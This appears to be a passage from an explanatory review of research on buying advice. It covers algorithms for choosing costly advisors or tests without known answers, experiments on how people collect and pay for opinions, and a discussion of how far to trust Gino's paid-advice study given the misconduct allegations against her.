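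Freedman and colleagues tested active selection on 20 simulated problems, each with 25 runs of 1,000 steps. The system recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which types of paper were more relevant. Active selection earned more than methods that asked for a fixed period and then stopped. It also did much better when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random.

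Part of this advantage may come from weak competitors. The fixed-period methods relied on the middle professor, whose rationality was 0.01. With the relevance scores in the paper's example, that professor picks the better of two paper types less than 52% of the time. A harder test would have compared active selection with a method that questioned the best professor for a fixed period.

In a second simulation, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests and the actions were giving one of two vaccines or none. A symptom survey cost $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a PCR test $62, before the researchers scaled the prices down. Active selection identified the better vaccine with few expensive tests. A method that chose vaccines at random and never tested earned slightly more on average because it had no testing costs, but it never learned which vaccine was better. Information that costs more than it earns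 during a trial may still be worth buying for later patients, whose benefit is not counted in a score that covers only the trial.

The mathematical guarantees are much weaker than one might expect from the simulations. Freedman and colleagues prove that a simple method that asks at random would learn the true values if it asked forever. Active selection approaches the best possible choice at each step as the number of simulated futures grows without limit. They have no bound on how far it falls short with a realistic amount of computing, so the only evidence of how well it performs under that limit comes from the simulations.

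The system is also given each teacher's rationality in advance. The researchers show how to estimate it from repeated comparisons of the same two items, but learning it while querying the teachers would make the problem much harder to solve.

### Learning without the correct answers

The hardest case is a buyer who doesn't know how good the advisors are and never learns the correct answers. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2023), in *MADDM*, propose a method for a long series of yes-or-no decisions with different stakes:

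1. Give every advisor a record of one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer.
2. For each decision, use Thompson sampling to draw an accuracy for each advisor, and estimate how much the advisor's answer would contribute at the current stakes.
3. Subtract the advisor's fee, ask the one with the highest result, and repeat until nobody's contribution exceeds their fee.
4. Combine the answers, relying on simple trust-weighted voting at first and more on Bayes' rule as the records grow.
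5. Treat the combined answer as correct, and update the advisors' records by an amount that depends on how confident the method is in it.

The estimate in step 2 can be too high because it measures how far an answer would move the probabilities, whether or not the answer could change the decision. In the running example, once the expert has answered, the formula would give a value of about 3.2 for asking the next colleague, even if everyone's accuracy were known. The true break-even fee is 0.68, and it is that high only because the decision-maker can go on to ask the others.

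Guo and colleagues tested MADDM on 1,000 decisions with 30 simulated advisors, and repeated this 100 times for each setting. Better advisors tended to charge more. They compared MADDM with three other methods: one always asked five advisors, another spent up to 10% of the amount at stake, and the third took a majority vote of three advisors chosen at random. With larger stakes, MADDM earned 20% more on average than the best of these.

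But when the average advisor was only slightly better than a coin toss, random voting did better than all the methods that tracked trust. If bad advisors outvote good ones early on, step 5 gives the bad ones more influence over later decisions. Asking all 30 advisors about the first ten decisions reduced this problem and raised average earnings, but it wasted money when most advisors were good. Guo and colleagues prove no guarantee for any of this, and they don't simulate advisors who copy one another, although copying could make the problem worse.

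*Online Algorithm for Unsupervised Sensor Selection* (Verma, Hanawal and colleagues, 2019) shows what a buyer who never sees the correct answers can be sure of learning. The buyer takes a series of tests in order, each adding to the cost, and looks for the best point to stop. The buyer uses the answer from the last test taken, and knows the fees but not the error rates. The method relies on the fact that one test's accuracy can exceed another's by at most the share of cases in which they disagree.

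Suppose you have a colleague's answer and are considering whether to pay the expert, again with 100 at stake. The two disagree 34% of the time, so replacing the colleague's answer with the expert's can't be worth more than 34. If the expert charges more than that, you can say no without knowing how accurate either of them is. The true gain is 20, so the expert isn't worth a fee between 20 and 34 either, but you can't tell this from the disagreement rate alone, because the expert might be right every time they disagree.

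Verma and colleagues call the condition that excludes such cases "weak dominance". It requires that, for every test beyond the best stopping point, the extra cost as a share of the stake is greater than the rate at which that test disagrees with the test at the best stopping point. The condition always holds if the last test is the best place to stop. They prove that their method learns the best stopping point whenever the condition holds, and that no method can succeed on any wider class of problems without further assumptions. For example, a buyer who knows that three advisors err independently could do better by working out their accuracies from how often they agree.

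The method can be slow to learn. Its total extra loss over T questions, compared with always stopping at the best point, grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), so halving the guaranteed average extra loss per question takes eight times as many questions. It takes only four times as many if every later test is right whenever an earlier one is.

Weak dominance may be fairly common in practice. *Sequential Learning without Feedback* (2016), an earlier paper on the same problem, reports that it typically held in real datasets, and that when it did, choosing tests without the correct answers worked about as well as choosing with them. But a buyer can't confirm weak dominance from the tests' answers alone, because that requires knowing which test is best.

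## How people buy advice and what paying does to them

In theory, a buyer keeps paying for opinions until the next one would cost more than it adds. Most experiments can't show whether people do this, because participants get a fixed amount of advice for free. The few experiments that let people choose how much advice to get, or charge them for it, suggest that buyers respond only weakly to its value. There is also some evidence that people follow advice more closely once they have paid for it.

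### How many opinions people collect

Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, had German students estimate the calories in a serving of each of 20 dishes. After a first estimate, the student saw one opinion, supposedly from an earlier participant, and could then ask for more, up to 20. The opinions were free, and each final estimate within 10% of the truth earned 10 euro cents.

In one experiment, 44 students saw opinions that were artificially similar to one another. In another, 58 students saw opinions that varied as much as real students' estimates do. The table shows averages per dish.

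| Opinions | First opinion, compared with the student's own | Opinions collected | Weight given to their average | Weight if every opinion counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Close | 7.3 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Similar | Distant | 8.8 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Varied | Close | 9.8 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Varied | Distant | 10.7 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

A rough estimate suggests that it was quite reasonable to stop at ten opinions. In the second experiment, the typical gap between an opinion and the average was about 164 calories. Suppose that every student and advisor had a typical error of this size, that the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, and that a dish had 500 calories. The student would have a 24% chance of earning the bonus without advice. Counting every opinion equally would raise this to 69% with ten opinions and 84% with twenty. The second ten would add only about 1.5 cents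 per dish on average.

However, the students wasted most of the advice they collected. Someone who gathers ten opinions and moves 20% of the way toward their average has a 30% chance of the bonus, compared with 33% for someone who asks for a single opinion and moves halfway toward it. These figures assume independent errors, which is plausible here because Hütter and Ache picked dishes for which people's average estimate was close to the truth.

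Students gave more weight to larger samples of opinions, but each extra opinion raised the weight by only 0.007 in the second experiment. People who know they will hardly change their minds should therefore buy fewer opinions, or decide in advance how to combine them.

Students also collected about one more opinion when the first was far from their own estimate. This makes sense for a yes-or-no question, because disagreement brings you closer to even odds. For a numerical estimate, it makes sense if you don't know how much people's estimates vary, because a distant first opinion suggests that they vary a lot and that a larger sample would help. If you already know everyone's typical error, a surprising answer is no reason to collect more, because the precision of the average depends only on how many opinions you have.

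### What people are willing to pay

*Willingness to pay for advice* (2008) describes experiments in which people named a price for advice after a priming task meant to make them think either more analytically or more intuitively. The analytical group offered substantially more, although the difference depended on how much people already knew about the decision. The priming did not change the quality of the advice, so at least one group was probably offering the wrong amount, but the result doesn't show which.

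*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) measured what people would pay for financial advice from an algorithm. In simple comparisons, they offered more when the algorithm came with a general or performance-based explanation than with no explanation, but these differences were no longer significant once the researchers controlled for other factors. An explanation can make advice more valuable by helping the client see when to ignore it, but it can also just make the advice sound better.

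Purchases are easier to judge when the value of the advice is known, as in the Toulouse experiment of Bregolin and colleagues. With seven green balls in the jar, buying more advice only from robots that had first said "green" would have gained a participant an average of 24.5 points per round after the fee. Buying every time would have gained 22.5. Buying half of the time whatever the robot had said, roughly as participants did, would have gained only about 11, even if they used the advice perfectly. Participants therefore lost more points by turning down cheap advice than by buying it from the wrong robots.

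People also buy worthless advice. In an experiment by Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015), people paid for predictions of coin tosses after a run of correct ones. Suppose you start out thinking there is a one in a million chance that a predictor knows how a coin will land. Each correct prediction doubles the odds. Four in a row would raise the chance to only 16 in a million, and 20 would make it about even. But someone who starts at 5% would reach 46% after four. So some buyers may have responded sensibly to the evidence but started from a belief they had no good reason to hold.

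### Choosing between biased sources

A buyer may also have to choose between sources with opposite biases. Suppose you are 70% sure that the answer to a question is yes, and you can consult either a source biased toward yes or one biased toward no. The better choice depends on whether biased sources make false claims or conceal inconvenient facts.

| Source | Report if the answer is yes | Report if the answer is no | Your accuracy after hearing it |
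|---|---|---|---|
| Favors yes, makes false claims | Always "yes" | "No" 60% of the time, otherwise "yes" | 88% |
| Favors no, makes false claims | "Yes" 60% of the time, otherwise "no" | Always "no" | 72% |
| Favors yes, conceals facts | "Yes" 60% of the time, otherwise nothing | Always nothing | 72% |
| Favors no, conceals facts | Always nothing | "No" 60% of the time, otherwise nothing | 88% |

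When two sources are biased in opposite directions, the better one to ask is the one that can give you a conclusive reason to change your mind. If biased sources make false claims, that is the source that shares your view, because it would disagree with you only if you were wrong. If they conceal facts, it is the source that opposes your view, because it would tell you about evidence that your own side would hide.

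People who simply prefer sources that agree with them will choose correctly in the first case and wrongly in the second. Jaquiery and Yeung's participants showed this preference in the dots task when they received no feedback.

### Whether people follow paid advice more closely

A fee, once paid, is gone whether or not the client follows the advice, so it should affect how much weight the advice gets only if the price is a sign of quality. *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* (Gino, 2008) reports three studies in which people gave more weight to advice they had paid for. Harvard later dismissed Gino after investigating alleged data fabrication in other papers. She denies the allegations, but these results need more caution than usual.

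In the first study, 73 students estimated the dates of events in US history. For one set of 15 questions, they could get advice for free before answering again, and for another set they could buy it for $4. They knew that the advice on each question was the estimate of a randomly chosen student from an earlier session. The average weight of advice was 0.46 when it was free and 0.72 when they had paid for it.

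Only 56% of the students bought the advice, while 95% accepted it when it was free. The buyers might have needed advice more, in which case even rational buyers would give paid advice more weight.

Gino tested whether self-selection could explain this. The buyers were about as confident in their first estimates as the others, judging by the ranges they gave. The same people also gave free advice much less weight than paid advice. But these results don't entirely rule out self-selection, because people may have bought advice only when they found that set of questions hard.

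In the second study, participants could not choose whether to buy advice. All 88 received free advice on one set of questions and had to pay $4 for advice on the other. On average, they gave the free advice a weight of 0.42 and the paid advice a weight of 0.62.

In the third study, 168 people said whether they wanted advice on ten questions, knowing that a coin toss would decide whether they had to pay for it. The fee was $1 for half and $2 for the rest. Of the three designs, this one best rules out self-selection, because everyone who got advice had accepted the risk of paying, and chance decided who paid.

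| Study | People compared | Weight of free advice | Weight of paid advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone who chose to get the advice | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 1 | The 41 buyers only | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 2 | All 88 participants, who had no choice | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 44 people who risked paying $1 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 36 people who risked paying $2 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The statistical evidence is weaker than the very low p-values suggest. The main tests in the first two studies compare averages for questions rather than for people. They show that the difference appeared on most questions, but not how much it varied from person to person. Other tests compare people, but their degrees of freedom imply that they used only about ten of the 41 buyers in the first study and 20 of the 88 participants in the second. These tests probably left out anyone for whom Gino could not calculate a weight on every question.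 A model that allowed for differences between people used most of the answers from the first study and estimated the effect of paying at 0.25.

Paying for advice did not necessarily improve people's estimates. If the student and the advisor each have a typical error of 10 years, and their errors are independent, weighting the two estimates equally is best and gives a typical error of 7.07 years. The buyers in the first study went from giving the advice slightly too little weight (0.46) to giving it far too much (0.72), which would raise the typical error from 7.09 to 7.73 years.

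Buying the advice was also a bad deal. Each right answer, meaning a date within ten years of the truth, earned 40 cents, so the advice had to produce ten more right answers out of 15 to cover its cost. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, averaging your estimate with an equally good advisor's adds at most about 2.5 right answers, worth $1. The third study had ten questions and paid 50 cents for each right answer, so by the same reasoning its advice was worth at most 83 cents.

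| Experiment | Greatest possible value of the advice | Fee | Share who bought or accepted the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toulouse, robot first said "green" | 46 points | 5 points | About half |
| Toulouse, robot first said "blue" | 0 points | 5 points | About half |
| Gino, first study | $1.00 | $4.00 | 56% |
| Gino, third study, lower fee | $0.83 | $0.50 on average | 52% |
| Gino, third study, higher fee | $0.83 | $1.00 on average | 43% |

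In each case, about half of the participants bought the advice, whether it was a bargain or cost four times its value. The tasks and participants were too different for an exact comparison, and chance could easily explain the difference between 52% and 43%. But the pattern suggests that people decide whether to buy mostly for reasons other than value for money, such as a general liking for advice or a reluctance to spend.

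### How far to trust Gino's study

In 2021 Harvard received allegations of misconduct in at least four of Gino's studies. In 2023 the bloggers at Data Colada published what they called evidence of fraud in four papers, and journals have retracted all four. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, uses Harvard's report to compare two versions of the data behind one of the papers, and argues that someone altered the data to produce the published result. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025).

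Gino denies the allegations and sued Harvard. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims. The judge emphasized that the ruling did not determine whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked him to reconsider one claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). She also argues that Harvard's finding on the most recent of the papers relied on a timeline that even its own forensic expert disagreed with. Harvard has a pending defamation claim against her, alleging that she gave it a falsified dataset in her defense.

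The papers in Harvard's case are from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020. *Data Falsificada #5 (Joe Leif Uri, 2026)*, a Data Colada post from November 2026, presents what its authors consider evidence of fraud in a fifth paper, from 2011. They also repeat their belief that many more of her papers contain fabricated data.

The 2008 study of paid advice is not one of these five papers. Doubts about Gino's other work make it less safe to assume that its data are sound, though they don't show that the data are false. For the 2011 paper, a co-author gave Data Colada an earlier version of the data to compare with Gino's. Gino wrote the 2008 paper alone, so no co-author could do the same. Many Co-Authors' *Living #136*, a web page about the origin of the 2008 paper's data, has no statement from her.

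Until independent researchers repeat the experiments, it is best to treat the paid-advice effect as a plausible hypothesis and give little weight to its exact size. The third study would be the most useful to repeat, because its coin toss separates the effect of paying from the choice to pay.

### Sunk costs or price as a sign of quality

If the effect is real, one explanation is the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people let money they can't recover influence what they do next. Someone who has paid $4 for advice may follow it to avoid feeling that they wasted the money, even if it makes their answer worse.

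Another explanation, that people assume expensive advice is better, does not fit these studies well. Participants knew that free and paid advice came from the same kind of source, and in the third study a coin toss decided who paid. Outside the studies, the assumption is often reasonable, since good advisors can usually charge more.

Gino favors the sunk-cost explanation, partly because people who paid $2 gave the advice more weight than people who paid $1 (0.65 compared with 0.51). But a similar gap appeared between people in the two groups who got the advice for free (0.47 compared with 0.38), although it fell just short of significance. Paying therefore raised the weight by 0.18 in the $2 group and 0.13 in the $1 group, which is not a significant difference. Sunk costs can't explain the gap among people who paid nothing. Perhaps those willing to risk $2 wanted advice more, or the higher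 price made the advice seem better even to those who got it for free.

Participants in the third study also rated the accuracy of each piece of advice from 1 to 7. These ratings were almost unrelated to how much weight they gave the advice (a correlation of 0.02). Gino takes this as evidence against the idea that people treat price as a sign of quality. But it would be strange if people didn't move further toward advice they considered more accurate, so the ratings may have been a poor measure of what they thought. A more direct test would be whether people who had paid rated the advice more highly than those who hadn't, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

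### Paying experts in advance

Gino describes two earlier studies that also found people use advice more when they pay for it, though the advisors in those studies were experts. Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal (2004) had people estimate the prices of backpacks and rewarded them for accuracy. Participants could give their advisor part of the potential reward, either before or after the task. Committing money led them to use the advice more and make more accurate estimates. Patt, Bowles and Cash (2006) found that paying an expert in advance made the advice more credible, so people used it more.

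These studies make it more plausible that paying affects how people use advice, and they don't rely on Gino's data. They are weaker evidence that sunk costs explain the effect, because paying an expert may also remind the client that the advice is valuable. Patt and colleagues' finding about credibility fits this second explanation better. In the backpack study, sharing the reward may also have led advisors to try harder and give better advice.

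Prepayment is more likely to improve accuracy when the advisor is an expert, because people usually give experts too little weight. Suppose your typical error is 10 and the expert's is 5, with independent errors. If you give the expert's estimate a weight of 0.46, your final estimate has a typical error of 5.87. At a weight of 0.72, the error falls to 4.56, close to the best possible 4.47. The same increase in weight made estimates worse when the advisor was only as accurate as you.

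The fee is still a crude remedy, because it would presumably lead clients to give more weight to bad advice too. A client who knows the expert's record can get the same improvement for free by using that record to decide how much weight to give the advice.

### When someone else pays the advisor

*Ignoring Good Advice* (Ronayne and Sgroi, 2018) examines what happens when an advisor is paid at no cost to the client. In its online experiment, 1,503 people guessed a series of coin tosses and answered ten questions from a visual IQ test. Each person's score on a task determined their chance of winning a 50-cent bonus. They could then keep their own score or replace it with that of another participant, the "adviser", whose score was sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

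The researchers explained how the switch would change each person's chance of winning. Participants accepted worse scores less than 3% of the time, but they rejected better ones about 25% of the time. Because they knew how good the advice was, uncertainty about the advisor can't explain these rejections. They rejected better scores more often on the IQ test, where the advisor's higher score reflected skill, than on the coin tosses, where it reflected luck.

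However, rejecting good advice cost little. If the advisor's score would have raised the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, refusing it cost 10 cents on average. Some people may have been happy to give up 10 cents to keep their own answers. Participants accepted better scores more often when they had more to gain, which also suggests that they were weighing the money against something else.

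In the basic version of the experiment, advisors earned 50 cents, the same as the bonus participants could win. When advisors earned $100 instead, participants accepted good advice 5.5 percentage points less often. In a third version, advisors earned an extra 25 cents for each person who accepted their score, which had no detectable effect. Ronayne and Sgroi conclude that people respond to how much the advisor earns, rather than to whether their own choice affects those earnings. But 25 cents is far less than $100, so people might still mind if accepting advice gave the advisor a large commission.

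The researchers think envy, which they measured with a questionnaire, is part of the explanation. When advisors earned 50 cents, more envious people were more likely to accept a better score on the IQ test. The predicted chance of accepting good advice was 71% for the least envious participant and 93% for the most envious. Envy may have motivated people to match the advisor's success. When advisors earned $100, this relationship was much weaker and no longer significant. The experiment varied pay but not envy, so the evidence that high pay reduces acceptance is stronger than the evidence that envy is the reason.

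Ronayne and Sgroi also found that people who scored as more prone to the sunk-cost fallacy on another questionnaire rejected good advice more often. They suggest that these people were reluctant to abandon answers they had worked on. If so, the fallacy can make people keep their own answers as well as follow advice they paid for. But the difference in how often the most and least susceptible participants rejected good advice was 21 percentage points for the coin tosses and 16 for the IQ test. If effort were the reason, the difference should have been larger for the IQ test, since guessing heads or tails takes hardly any work.

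A client who pays a fee may follow the advice to avoid feeling that the money was wasted. When someone else rewards the advisor, the client has no money to waste but may resent how much the advisor earns, and so may be less willing to follow the advice. Outside the laboratory, high pay could also suggest that the advisor is very skilled or has a reason to mislead. Neither possibility mattered to Ronayne and Sgroi's participants, because they already knew whether the advice would help.

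The two experiments separate the effect of paying for advice from the effect of seeing the advisor rewarded. In Gino's first two studies, the $4 came out of the participant's earnings, and the students who had supplied the advice received none of it. In Ronayne and Sgroi's, the advisor received $100 that the participant had not paid. When a client pays a lawyer $500, the client's cost is also the lawyer's reward, so the two effects may partly cancel out. The backpack study is closer to this situation because the decision-maker paid the advisor. Paying in advance still increased the use of advice, which suggests that the effect of paying can outweigh any resentment, at least when the sums are small.

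If both effects are real, people should be least receptive to highly paid advisors whom someone else has hired for them. For example, a manager might listen less to an expensive consultant if head office hired the consultant than if the fee came from the manager's own budget. A company could test this by randomly deciding which budget pays for each consultation.
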